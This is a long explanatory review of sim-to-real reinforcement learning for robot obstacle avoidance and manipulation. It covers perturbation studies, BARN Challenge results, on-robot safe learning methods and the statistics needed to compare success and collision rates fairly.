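A real robot has to cope with noisy sensors, missed obstacles and delays all at once, so its success rate alone cannot show which of them caused a failure. Xu and colleagues, who trained the NavRL drone, tried to separate these causes in a follow-up called NavRL++ (2026). They trained a policy in a clean simulation and then tested it with one disturbance at a time, in an area 40 metres square with up to 400 fixed and 100 moving obstacles. They used these disturbances:

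- Sensor noise: random errors in the measured positions and speeds of the obstacles and the robot.
- Perception failure: a 30% chance of missing a moving obstacle that the robot should have detected.
- Delay: up to 0.1 seconds before sensor data reach the policy, and up to 0.04 seconds before a command takes effect.
- Control response: a robot that reacts up to 40% more weakly or more strongly to commands than it did in training.

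Perception failure lowered the success rate the most, by more than 5 percentage points at every obstacle density. Each of the other causes typically lowered it by 1 to 3 points. All the causes together lowered it by more than 10 points, and by more than 15 in the most crowded setting.

This order makes sense because a robot cannot avoid an obstacle it has not detected, while a slightly late or noisy measurement still shows roughly where the obstacle is. But the order also depends on how large Xu and colleagues made each disturbance. They based the sizes on measurements and on experience with their own robots, so a robot with better detection and a slower computer might suffer most from delay. In another simulated test, the success rate among moving obstacles fell from 88.3% when the policy chose an action 50 times a second to 72.9% when it chose only twice a second. At the slower rate, a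 robot moving at its top speed of 2 metres per second could travel a metre between decisions.

The disturbances hardly mattered when all the obstacles stood still. Even with every disturbance active, the policy trained in the clean simulation succeeded in more than 99% of 10,000 runs at each obstacle density.

Xu and colleagues then continued the training with all the disturbances switched on, a step they call "perturbation-aware fine-tuning". It takes place entirely in simulation, so it is a second stage of domain randomisation rather than physical retraining. Its ranges are based on earlier experience with real robots. In the most crowded setting with moving obstacles, it raised the success rate from 76.5% to 84.0%, again over 10,000 runs each.

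This worked only for a policy with a short memory, which received the last two seconds of data about the robot's own motion and the moving obstacles around it. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier design that saw only the present moment, its average success rate fell from 92.9% to 77.3%. It did worse even among fixed obstacles, where its success rate fell from 99.6% to 66.4% in the least crowded setting. They do not explain this, but a policy without memory may be unable to tell empty space from a missed obstacle, and so become too cautious everywhere. Policies with memory also did better in Chaffre and colleagues' real trials. With staged training, the policy that saw one camera frame succeeded in 32% of runs, while the two that also used earlier frames succeeded in 42% and 47%.

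All of Xu and colleagues' success rates come from simulation. In a second simulator with different physics, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 81% to 94% of runs among moving obstacles, with 100 runs at each density. They also ran it on a real drone and a four-legged robot, which avoided pedestrians, but a safety filter was active and they don't report the number of trials. Their ranking of the causes is therefore well measured in simulation but still needs testing on a real robot.

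### Do simulated rankings hold in the real world?

Xu and colleagues report nearly perfect results among fixed obstacles, but He and colleagues' Jackal had an 8% collision rate among cylinders that did not move either. The amount of free space may explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues report that their policy can struggle in gaps with less than 10 to 20 centimetres to spare on each side. Even a small error in position or timing can cause a collision in such gaps.

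The BARN Challenge tests such gaps. In its first round, each team's software drives a simulated Jackal through 50 unfamiliar courses, ten times each. The best teams then compete with real Jackals on three courses built from cardboard boxes, which leave only a few centimetres around the robot. A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without hitting anything.

Temple University's team won the simulated round in 2022 with an average score of 0.2415. A failed run scored zero and a successful one scored at most 0.25, depending on speed, so the team must have succeeded in at least 96.6% of its 500 simulated runs.

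The organisers had meant to use the same software in the physical final. But none of the three finalists' systems could complete a real run without a collision, so the organisers gave each team 30 minutes on each course to adjust its software. Temple's system, the only one that used reinforcement learning, still came last.

The organisers described the next two contests in papers with the same title (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2023, 2024). The table lists each year's finalists in order of simulated score.

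| Year | Finalists, best simulated score first | Counted real runs without a collision, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Temple, UT Austin, Virginia | 2, 8 and 4 out of 9 |
| 2023 | KU Leuven and Flanders Make, Inventec, Almería, UT Austin, Temple, Virginia | 9, 6, 5, 3, 0 and 4 out of 9 |
| 2024 | KAIST, Hong Kong PolyU, EIT-NUS, Nanyang | 6, 5, 0 and 5 out of 9 |

The winner of the simulated round also won the physical final in two of the three years, but lower places were less predictable. In 2024, the team that came third in simulation failed every real run, and the team that came fourth finished second in the physical final.

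These figures overstate how reliable the real robots were, because each team had up to five timed runs on each course and only the best three counted. Inventec's 2023 result was six successes in nine counted runs, but it succeeded in eight of its 15 runs overall. Nanyang's five successes in nine counted runs in 2024 were its only successes in 15 runs.

Xiao and colleagues drew too broad a conclusion when they wrote that the 2024 contest showed no significant sim-to-real gap. They pointed to the team from KAIST, which won both rounds with a policy that imitated the previous year's winning program. But KAIST's robot failed all five runs on the hardest course, and it used an extra safety check that had not been active in simulation. The EIT-NUS system failed all 15 of its real runs, although it must have succeeded in at least three quarters of its simulated runs, by the same reasoning as for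 Temple's score.

The teams' adjustments also mean that the physical finals do not measure zero-shot transfer. The closest test was in 2023, when Temple's team could not travel to the contest. The organisers ran its software from the simulated round unadjusted, and the robot failed every run. For the 2025 contest, the organisers planned to add moving obstacles and to test zero-shot transfer by starting each course with "cold trials", which teams would have to run before adjusting their software.

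In the 2022 contest, Temple's team used a policy it had trained on a TurtleBot2, which is smaller than the contest's Jackal. Most of its real collisions were light scrapes along the robot's side. The team blamed the difference in size and the fact that the real courses were all narrow, while the simulated ones included open spaces. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy had won the simulated round with a Jackal.

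Delay seems to have mattered too. After enough successful runs, UT Austin's team tried driving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and most of those attempts ended in collisions. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to the software not allowing for delay accurately. At 1 metre per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds means the robot travels another 10 centimetres before it reacts, which is more than the free space around it.

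### A 6-point loss in simulation and a 68-point loss on the robot

To find the causes, Wang and colleagues removed one part of their design at a time and tested each version in simulation and on the real robot. Their policy learned by imitating 1,500 simulated demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. It uses images from a camera on the arm's wrist, and separate software blacks out everything except the retractor. This mask is meant to make images of a real operating room look more like those from the simulator.

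In the real trials, a surgeon held the retractor in a model of an abdomen while the arm approached, and let go once the gripper had closed. Each version had 50 simulated and 50 real trials. The table shows results for five of the eight versions.

| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the real robot | Real trials with contact before the grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 94% | 90% | 1 of 50 |
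| Without the mask | 88% | 22% | 29 of 50 |
| Without smoothed movements | 86% | 54% | 5 of 50 |
| Without a separate straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 14 of 50 |
| Without practice at recovering from errors | 80% | 78% | 3 of 50 |

Removing the mask lowered the score by 6 points in simulation and by 68 on the real robot. Of the eight versions, the one without the mask ranked third in simulation and last on the robot, while the one without recovery practice ranked last in simulation and third on the robot.

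The mask probably seemed unimportant because the simulated scene contained little for it to hide. The scene included a simple hand and a shape that stood for tissue, but no model abdomen, surgeon or full operating room. Without the mask, the real camera images were unlike anything in the policy's training.

The 68-point loss is harder to interpret because the two tests also defined success differently. On the real robot, any contact with the surgeon's hand, the retractor or the model abdomen before the grasp counted as a failure. In simulation, a trial succeeded if the gripper closed on the retractor and kept hold of it, regardless of earlier contact. If all 29 of the unmasked version's early contacts had ended in successful grasps, its real success rate would have been 80% instead of 22%. Much of the apparent loss may therefore come from contacts that would not have counted as failures in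 simulation. This makes the result more worrying for safety, because the simulated score did not measure the most common kind of failure on the robot.

### When success and safety fall together

If every collision counts as a failed run, the outcomes must add up:

successes + collisions + other failures = 100%

Success and safety therefore both fall when the move to hardware adds more collisions than it removes other failures. On He and colleagues' robot, collisions rose by 6.3 points and other failures also rose, by about 2. Lucchi and colleagues' robot also collided more often, but its success rate rose because it no longer timed out.

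The type of error often determines which failures increase. A robot that misjudges an obstacle's position, its own width or its stopping distance tends to hit things on the way to its goal, which reduces both success and safety. The scrapes along the side of Temple's robot fit this pattern, as do the contacts Wang and colleagues' arm made without its mask.

Other errors spoil only the final, precise part of a task. The air-hockey policy lost most of its scoring ability on the real table, but the arm stayed almost entirely within its safety limits. Wang and colleagues' arm is a less extreme example. It succeeded less often without smoothed movements (54%) than without the straight final approach (68%), but it also made early contact in fewer trials (5 against 14). More than half of its failures without smoothing were harmless misses to one side of the retractor.

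Caution can also keep a robot safe but make it less successful. In 2022, the BARN organisers tried a widely used conventional planner on the real courses. It was safe compared with the teams' systems, but often got stuck in narrow spaces. Xu and colleagues' safety filter can have the same effect, because it stops the robot when it finds no safe velocity. In such cases, a low success rate is evidence that the robot is not very useful, but not that it is dangerous.

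Safety can also decline while task performance holds up, if the performance measure leaves out the unsafe behaviour. In the *SPiDR* walking experiment, the two training methods lost a similar amount of reward on the real robot, but only one kept the robot within its safety budget.

If every run with a collision counts as a failure, the collision rate can be no higher than the failure rate. He and colleagues report 90% success, which limits the collision rate to at most 10%, close to the 8% they measured. The limit is much looser for Chaffre and colleagues' best policy, which succeeded in 47% of its runs and could have collided in anywhere from none to 53% of them. Retraining on the robot could raise the success rate by eliminating timeouts, without changing the number of collisions.

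## Whether learning on the robot makes it safer

Even if a robot collides less after physical training, it may have hit many things during that training, and it may be safer only in the place where it trained. Most experiments measure only one of these outcomes, and several did not start with a policy trained in simulation.

### Collisions before and after learning

In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted collisions before, during and after learning on a real robot. A Franka arm had to touch a target on a table without hitting the blocks around it. The arm received images from one fixed camera and moved within a 25-by-25-centimetre area.

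The starting policy came from recordings of the real arm, not from a simulator. A person steered the arm through 200 runs, and it touched an obstacle in 50 of them. These failures help the training program learn what leads to a collision. In simulated tests, policies trained mostly on safe recordings earned high rewards but often broke the safety limits.

The arm then had to deal with three new layouts, which changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles. It continued to learn in each one. To avoid the early drop in performance that ordinary fine-tuning often causes, Cao and colleagues freeze the old policy and train a new one beside it. At each step both policies propose a movement, and critics estimate the future reward and safety cost of each proposal. The program then calculates

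score = reward / largest possible reward − cost / largest possible cost

and is more likely to choose the proposal with the higher score. At the setting listed in the paper, however, the choice is close to a coin toss. The chance of choosing a proposal is proportional to exp(score / 10), and two scores can differ by at most about 2, so the better proposal wins at most 55% of the time. If the real arm used this setting, the untrained new policy controlled nearly half of its movements from the start.

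Cao and colleagues ran 20 tests in each layout at each stage. The table adds up the three layouts.

| | Before learning | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 18 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 35 of 60 |
| Hit an obstacle | 32 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

Collisions fell from 32 to 14, a drop too large to be easily explained by chance, so the final policy was safer in these layouts. Only one layout showed a clear improvement on its own, from 12 collisions in 20 tests to 4. The arm still hit something in almost a quarter of its runs. An appendix to the paper describes the learning as free of violations, which contradicts these counts.

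The paper describes the practice as 40 gradient steps in one place and 40 trials in another, so the amount is unclear. If it was 40 trials, the collision rate during learning implies about 17 collisions. The new policy then avoided about 30 collisions per hundred runs, so it would take about 55 more runs to prevent as many collisions as the practice caused. That may be acceptable when the obstacles are blocks on a table, but not when they are people.

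Li, Lei and colleagues also used a Franka arm in *Failure-Aware RL* (2026). In one task, the arm had to push an object to a target while a person moved a decorative flower around at random as an obstacle. In the other two, it had to push an object past a wall without hitting the wall, and knock a ball towards a target without letting the ball leave the field.

For each task, people spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the arm through examples of doing the task, escaping from trouble and failing. The first two sets trained a task policy and a recovery policy, respectively. All the examples of success and failure were used to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. During practice, the world model estimated the chance that the task policy would cause a failure within the next few steps. If the chance was too high, the recovery policy acted instead.

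Over 50 practice runs per task, this arrangement reduced failures by an average of 73.1% compared with the same kind of learning without it. The published chart counts steps that ended in failure, not failed runs, so one long contact could count several times. The result covers only the practice period, when the recovery policy was available. Li and colleagues do not report how often the final policy hit the flower, with or without the recovery policy.

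In the moving-obstacle task, the average total reward rose from 321 to 385 with failure prevention and from 263 to 308 without it, though these figures varied widely between runs. Averaged over the three tasks, the reward rose by 11.3% with failure prevention, and the same calculation gives 15.0% without it. The policies with failure prevention started from higher scores, so their smaller percentage gain doesn't show that prevention slowed learning, but it gives little support to the idea that preventing failures also speeds up learning.

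### Harm during learning

Crashes are hardest to prevent while a policy is still learning by trial and error. *SAFER* (Srouji, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) trained a collision-avoidance policy on wheeled office robots, without a simulator. The system corrects a human driver's commands, using a lidar and ultrasonic sensors that can detect glass the lidar may miss.

An automatic brake protects the robot. The program predicts where the robot will be if it keeps its present speed and direction for a time

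t = reaction time + v / 2a

where v is its speed and a is its strongest braking. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second, can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared and takes 0.1 seconds to react. Then t is 0.6 seconds, in which the robot would travel 30 centimetres. That is exactly the distance it needs to stop: 5 centimetres before it reacts and 25 while it brakes. If there is an obstacle on this stretch, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

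If the nearest obstacle is further away but within twice that time, the learned policy proposes a new speed and turn. A search program then checks 25 similar commands and chooses the best. If no obstacle is within that range, the driver's command goes through unchanged.

The policy loses 35 points each time the brake comes on, and smaller amounts for driving slowly, passing close to obstacles or departing from the driver's command. It can therefore learn from emergency stops instead of crashes. The driver tried to crash the robot during training to give it more practice. Srouji and colleagues say that the brake kept crashes to a minimum, but they do not report how many there were.

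To test the finished system, an experienced driver followed set routes for an hour with each version in a part of the office where the robot had not trained.

| Version | Collisions | Emergency stops | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 14 | none possible | 0.47 m/s |
| Brake | 4 | 27 | 0.31 m/s |
| Brake and conventional search | 2 | 7 | 0.44 m/s |
| Brake and learned policy | 3 | 8 | 0.53 m/s |
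| Brake, learned policy and small search | 1 | 3 | 0.51 m/s |

The full system had 13 fewer collisions than the driver alone, and the brake by itself prevented ten of those. Adding the learned policy prevented only one more, but it greatly reduced the number of emergency stops, and the robot drove faster.

A separate test with more trials had a similar result. A simple program drove the robot towards a partly closed door 30 times and towards an approaching person 30 times. With only the brake, the robot collided in 12 of the 60 trials and never completed the task. Adding the learned policy made it hardly any safer, with 11 collisions, but it completed the task in 42 trials. Collisions fell to one only when the small search was added as well. The conventional search, which checks 2,500 commands and involves no learning, had five collisions.

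### How much of the safety comes from the brake

The crash count during learning can therefore be low even if the policy has learned nothing about avoiding obstacles, because a brake stops the robot each time the policy steers at one. Switching the brake off would reveal this, as switching off the safety filter did for Corsi and colleagues. Srouji and colleagues left the brake on in every test of their policy, so its collision rate without the brake is unknown.

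Another way to measure safety is to count how often the safety mechanism takes over. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this with a four-legged robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*. They wanted to prevent falls, and there were no obstacles. The robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of learning.

Two policies share control of the robot. A learner tries to improve at the task, and a recovery policy takes over when the body is too low or tilts too far. These height and tilt limits have to leave the recovery policy enough time to save the robot, so the researchers adjusted them on the real machine while it made random movements.

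Deciding when to return control to the learner is harder than deciding when to take it. If the learner regained control as soon as the robot was upright, it might tip the robot over again, and control would switch back and forth. The program therefore uses a simplified model of the robot's physics to predict the robot's positions over the next few steps with the learner in control. It returns control only if none of those positions would trigger another takeover.

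The learner loses one point for each step in which the recovery policy controls the robot. The program records this penalty against the action the learner proposed, not the one the robot carried out, so the learner comes to avoid proposing actions that lead to takeovers. Li and colleagues' system for the Franka arm instead records the recovery policy's actions and trains the task policy on them.

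In *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022), a blog post about the project, Yang reports that the robot never fell while learning to walk efficiently or to place its feet close to a single line. All four falls happened while it was learning to balance on two legs.

In the efficient walking task, use of the recovery policy fell from 20% to almost zero, so by the end the learner was keeping the robot upright with very little help. In the balancing task, use of the recovery policy fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, which means the low number of falls was due in large part to that policy. Safety still depended most on the recovery policy in balancing, the only task in which the robot started with a policy trained in simulation.

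A recovery policy can also fail. *SafeExplorer* (2026) examines learning under recovery policies of different quality, including a weak one for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Training had penalised strong motor commands so heavily that this policy could not make the forceful corrections the robot needed. Even if such a policy intervenes constantly, the robot may still fall.

Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *SafeAPT*, avoided the need for a rescue by carefully choosing what the robot tried. They first used simulation to build a large collection of policies for hitting a hockey puck with a robot arm, each sending the puck to a different part of the table. They tested every policy at several levels of friction. Its safety score was the smallest distance between the puck and the table's edge in any of those tests.

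On the real table, a statistical model uses the results so far to predict how each policy's score differs from its score in simulation. The robot may try a policy only if

predicted score − κ × uncertainty ≥ safety limit

where κ is a number that sets how cautious the robot should be. Among the policies that pass, the program picks the one most likely to improve the reward. After each shot it updates its predictions, so policies that looked too risky at first may become available later.

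Kaushik and colleagues had a robot shoot a puck that had to stay at least 10 centimetres from the edge. Their method chose between simulated policies, using real results to correct the simulated safety scores. The puck stayed within the limit in all eight experiments of up to 15 shots each. When they left the scores uncorrected, it broke the limit an average of 4.4 times per experiment. This is good evidence that a few minutes of real data can make the choice between simulated policies safer, even during learning. However, the method only selects from existing policies, and the experiments tested a limit on a puck's position rather than whether a robot avoids obstacles.

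### Staying safe where the robot did not practise

A robot that practises in one place may lose abilities it needs elsewhere. Cao and colleagues tested their arm in the layouts where it had just practised, but did not report how it then performed back in the original layout.

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested a policy both on targets used in its real-robot training and on targets left out of it. They first trained a KUKA arm in widely randomised simulations to reach and hold four target positions. The arm moved only two joints, and turning either too far counted as a safety violation and ended the run. They then trained the real arm on one target at a time, with 100 runs of up to 10 seconds each, or at most about 17 minutes per target. They repeated this for five training seeds.

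The simulation-trained policy already broke the safety limits at some targets. Further training for reward alone made this worse, because the arm learned to move faster, overshot the target and hit its joint limits. The arm did not recover during the remaining practice. When the training also included the safety cost, the arm stayed within the original safety limits on average and gradually approached a much stricter limit. Part of this improvement came from moving more slowly or keeping away from a target close to a joint limit, so the arm did less of its task.

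To preserve what the policy had learned in simulation, Josifovski and colleagues add a penalty for changing the network:

penalty = (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ is one of the network's weights, wᵢ* is its value at the end of simulated training, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the policy's actions in simulation depend on it. The constant λ, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the penalty if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.0005 if Fᵢ is 0.1. Training can therefore change the unimportant weights freely while the important ones stay close to their old values.

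Without this penalty, the policy adapted faster to each target but did noticeably worse on the other three. With it, the policy did almost equally well on all four, and was the only version to beat the original policy across all four targets when reward and safety cost were added together. But the penalty also made the arm take longer to become safe where the simulation-trained policy was poor.

The same method also improved performance on a grasping task in which the arm had to avoid hitting the stand that held a box. After about half an hour of practice with the box in one position, grasping success on the real robot rose from 20% to 60%. The average safety cost went from −0.1 to 0.0, where a negative number means violations. The results cover five training seeds. If each was tested once, the rates correspond to one success before practice and three after. This evidence is promising but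 very limited, and the paper does not report how many collisions occurred.

To test whether the robot stayed safe elsewhere, these experiments only had the same arm reach other targets in the same laboratory. Josifovski and colleagues assume that any later change in the robot or its surroundings falls within the range they varied in simulation, and their method cannot detect a change outside that range. Each new version of the policy also took control of the arm without passing a test first.

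### Testing a policy before it takes over

Tangri and Calliess address that last problem with Dejavu, their November 2026 method for approving a new policy from recordings of an old one. The program trains a candidate in simulation, starting from the policy now in use, then freezes the candidate. The candidate controls the robot only after passing the test.

Suppose the current policy passes an obstacle on the left in 80% of runs and on the right in 20%. It never collides on the left but collides in 10% of its runs on the right, so 1,000 recorded runs will include about 20 collisions. A candidate policy that chooses each side half the time would go right 2.5 times as often. Dejavu therefore counts each collision 2.5 times and estimates 50 collisions per 1,000 runs, or 5%. That is the candidate's correct collision rate, although it has never driven the robot.

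For a run with many decisions, the method multiplies the ratios for all the actions up to when the cost occurs. If the two policies behave very differently, a few unusual runs get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unreliable. The method caps the weights, and its guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cap. In practice, this means training each candidate to stay close to the current policy, so the robot improves in small steps. The method cannot use the recordings to judge a candidate that does something the current policy never does.

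An estimate of 5% based on 20 collisions could easily be too low, so Dejavu calculates an upper limit using an imaginary bet against the claim that the candidate is unsafe. The stake starts at 1, grows after recorded runs with a low weighted cost and shrinks after runs with a high one. If the candidate is unsafe, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A stake of 20 is therefore enough evidence to approve the candidate at the 5% level. The program can check the stake after every batch of recordings and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

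A robot that keeps improving will need many such tests, and a 5% risk in each would soon add up. Tangri and Calliess set a limit on the total risk over the robot's lifetime and divide it among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the limit, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The shares never add up to more than the limit, however many tests there are. Dejavu also passes the share of a successful test on to the next one, so that later tests do not become too strict to pass.

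The guarantee covers the average cost of each policy the program approves, with later costs in a run counting for less, but it does not cover individual collisions. The collisions in the recordings are real, and the current policy caused them.

All three published benchmarks are simulated, with a second simulator standing in for the real world. Dejavu kept to the cost limit in all three. A standard constrained learning method that trained directly in the second simulator earned the highest rewards, but it often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. These results support testing policies before deployment, but the evidence so far comes only from simulation.

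### When a simulated start makes learning harder

A simulation-trained policy is not always a helpful place to start, although everything above assumes it is. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found an exception in *On-Robot Learning With Equivariant Models*. They taught a UR5 arm four tasks with objects on a table, both from scratch and starting from a simulation-trained policy. Their networks have symmetry built in, so if the scene turns by 90 degrees, the chosen movement turns with it. The robot doesn't have to learn the same movement separately for each direction, so it can learn a simple task from scratch in an hour or two.

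In three of the tasks, starting from the simulation-trained policy saved about 500 steps of practice and led to the same final performance as learning from scratch. In the fourth task, pushing a block to a marked area, the arm succeeded in 46 of 50 tests after about an hour of learning from scratch. The simulation-trained policy succeeded in 35 of 50 with no further learning. When the arm continued training from that policy, it performed very poorly and did not recover, according to learning curves averaged over three runs.

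Wang and colleagues found that the arm had learned in simulation to press down on the top of the block and slide it along. This worked without much force because the simulated contact was slightly soft. On the real table, pressing down could trigger the arm's protective stop. The arm that learned from scratch usually pushed the block from the side. They suggest that the arm trained in simulation first had to unlearn its habit, and that this prevented it from finding the better method in the time available.

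The experiment involved just one task and measured success at pushing, not collisions. But it suggests that a robot with an unsafe habit from simulation may have to repeat it many times on hardware before it learns to do something else. In obstacle avoidance, each repetition could be a collision.

### The evidence on collisions

Only the *FOSP* experiment compares collision counts before and after learning on the robot, and its policy never trained in a simulator. The closest result for a policy trained in simulation comes from Kang and colleagues' drone, which flew much further after an hour of real practice, though each policy had only five test flights. Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that a short period of real practice can reduce collisions with stationary obstacles.

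There is less evidence for moving obstacles. Li and colleagues measured failures during practice and rewards afterwards, while Srouji and colleagues compared finished systems with the brake always enabled. Neither experiment shows whether practice made the policy itself less likely to hit a moving person or object.

The successful examples also began with policies that collided often. Cao and colleagues' arm hit something in more than half of its runs before learning on the robot. The wheeled robots tested by Lucchi and colleagues and by He and colleagues had far lower collision rates with no practice on hardware. Their tasks and sensors were different, so the rates can't be used to rank the methods. The evidence for retraining comes from improving poor policies, and none of these experiments tested whether it would make an already good one safer.

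## How far the reported comparisons can be trusted

Researchers usually support the claim that retraining helped by comparing success rates before and after it. These rates often come from very few trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which reported experiments on a real robot. Nineteen of the 89 never give the number of trials. Among the papers that give a number for each task or condition, the most common is ten. Tests of obstacle avoidance can be just as small. Ikeshima and colleagues tested each version of their arm in ten real trials, and Kang and colleagues flew each drone policy five times per corridor.

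### What ten trials can show

Imagine a robot that reaches its goal in 4 of 10 trials before physical retraining and in 8 of 10 after it. The success rate has doubled, but both rates are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval shows by how much. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repetitions. The Wilson method works well for small numbers of trials:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

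If one policy succeeds in four of ten trials and another in eight of ten, the 95% Wilson intervals for their true success rates are 17% to 69% and 49% to 94%. Over many trials, the first policy might therefore succeed two times in three, and the second only half the time.

Overlapping intervals do not settle whether the policies differ, so a separate test is needed. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if retraining had changed nothing. The 12 successes and 8 failures would then be like 20 shuffled cards, dealt into a "before" pile and an "after" pile of ten each. About 17% of deals would split the successes at least as unevenly as 4 and 8, in either direction. This gives a p-value of 0.17, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

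There are too few trials to tell whether retraining helped. The p-value of 0.17 does not show that retraining failed, since a true gain of 40 percentage points fits the data well. It also does not mean that retraining has a 17% chance of being useless. The same success rates over more trials, with 8 successes in 20 before retraining and 16 in 20 after, would give a p-value of 0.02.

Smaller gains take far more trials to detect. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, calculate that it takes about 356 trials per policy to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. With that many trials, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. By the same formula, a rise from 40% to 80% needs only about 23 trials per policy.

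*RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated test tasks, reports that ten trials leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials per task to resolve differences smaller than 10 points. A hundred trials can measure one policy's success rate to within about 10 points, but that is too few to reliably detect a 10-point difference between two policies, because both rates are uncertain. If the true success rates were 60% and 70%, 100 trials of each policy would show a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time.

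### Why safety takes more trials than success

A safe robot rarely collides, so estimating its collision rate takes many trials. A robot with a true collision rate of 13.9% would still have a 5% chance of completing 20 trials without a collision, so 20 collision-free trials can only rule out rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a collision, or 473 trials if there is one collision.

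Comparing two low collision rates is even harder. The robot in He and colleagues' study collided in 8.0% of its 500 real trials. If retraining cut that rate to 2%, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require about 206 trials each of the original and retrained policies. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the same chance would require about 2,300 trials of each.

Little can be concluded from collision counts as small as those for Lucchi and colleagues' wheeled robot, which had 3 collisions in 100 simulated trials and 5 in 100 real ones. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.0% to 8.5% for the simulation and 2.2% to 11.2% for the real robot, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.72. The real robot may have been several times as likely to collide as the simulated one, or slightly less likely.

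Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they assume that the trials are independent. Lucchi and colleagues moved the real obstacles only once every ten trials, so one difficult layout could have caused several of the five collisions. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per layout and ρ is the correlation between results from the same layout, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.2, the 100 real trials would provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

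Gao and colleagues point out that a run of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial. Recording more steps is therefore no substitute for running more trials, and the 99% safety rate that He and colleagues calculated over individual states is much less certain than it would be if each state were a separate trial.

### Repeated trials and repeated training

More trials of one policy also don't show how another policy trained by the same method would perform. Suppose a method produces policies that succeed 90%, 60% or 30% of the time, depending on the training seed. A team that trains once and happens to get the 90% policy could run 1,000 trials and report an interval of about 88% to 92%. The interval would be accurate for that policy, but the method's average success rate is 60%.

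Deciding whether to put a particular policy on a robot requires many trials of that policy, but deciding whether to use physical retraining at all requires several training runs, because retraining may improve one policy and worsen another. Even the three seeds that As and colleagues used for each retraining experiment are a small sample. If retraining were equally likely to help or harm, all three runs would still show an improvement one time in eight.

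A hundred trials spread over five seeds are not a hundred independent trials, because trials of the same policy share its strengths and weaknesses, and trials in the same layout share its obstacles.

### Gains that retraining did not cause

More data cannot fix a comparison in which something besides retraining changed. A robot tested in the room where it practised, as Cao and colleagues' arm was, may have learned where those particular obstacles stand, so its improvement there may not carry over to other rooms.

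Retraining a policy on a real robot also gives it more training overall, which could by itself explain an improvement. Xu and colleagues raised their policy's success rate among dense moving obstacles by 7.5 points with further training in simulation alone. If a team had seen a similar gain after extra training on a real robot, it might have credited the hardware. To separate the effect of the hardware from that of more training, a study has to give some policies an equal amount of extra training in simulation.

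Changes in the robot or its surroundings can also distort a comparison. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After they reorganised the laboratory, the same policy failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (p ≈ 0.002). If they had retrained the policy between the two tests, they might have blamed the retraining for the failures.

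A recalibrated camera or a fresh battery can make retraining look successful even if the retraining itself did not help. This is a particular risk because engineers watch the robot closely during the hours of retraining and fix whatever they notice.

The people running the test can also affect the result. In one trial described by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot poured ice into a sink, hesitated and then tipped the cup over on the table. Two of the three team members watching counted the trial as a failure and the third as a success. An operator who knows which policy has been retrained may unintentionally judge such cases in its favour or put the obstacles back in slightly easier places.

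Operators also stop trials to prevent damage, which can distort the collision rate. Suppose that in 20 trials a robot finishes 14 safely, collides in 2, and is stopped by the operator in the other 4 as it heads for a box. If the team discards those 4, the collision rate is 2 in 16, or 12.5%. If all 4 would have ended in collisions, the rate without intervention would have been 6 in 20, or 30%. An operator who stops the robot more readily in the second round of tests could therefore make the retrained policy look safer.

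Choosing the best version of a policy after seeing its test results also creates a false gain. For example, a team might retrain a policy that succeeds half the time and learns nothing from practice. If the team saves six versions, or checkpoints, during retraining and tests each in ten trials, there is a 68% chance that at least one will succeed 7 or more times. Reporting that score would make it seem that practice helped.

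*Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022), which did not involve physical retraining, states that its scores are averages of the ten best results from 80 to 90 tests run during training. Selecting the best results favours lucky ones, but each test combines 612 trials, so luck probably adds only a few points. With ten trials per checkpoint, it could add 20 or 30. Choosing a checkpoint using one set of trials and reporting its score on a new set would avoid this bias.

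The decision to retrain can bias the comparison, since teams tend to retrain policies that have just done badly. A policy with a true success rate of 60% will succeed in four or fewer of ten trials about one time in six. Over its next ten trials, it will average six successes even without retraining. Teams should therefore test the original policy again alongside the retrained one.

### A fairer comparison

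A team could avoid these faults by training five policies in simulation from different seeds and making three versions of each. One version stays unchanged, one gets further training in simulation, and one gets further training on the robot. The team would fix the amount of extra training in advance and test the final policy from each run. It could match the two kinds of training by number of learning updates or by hours. Matching by hours is a tougher test of physical training, because a simulator produces far more experience per hour.

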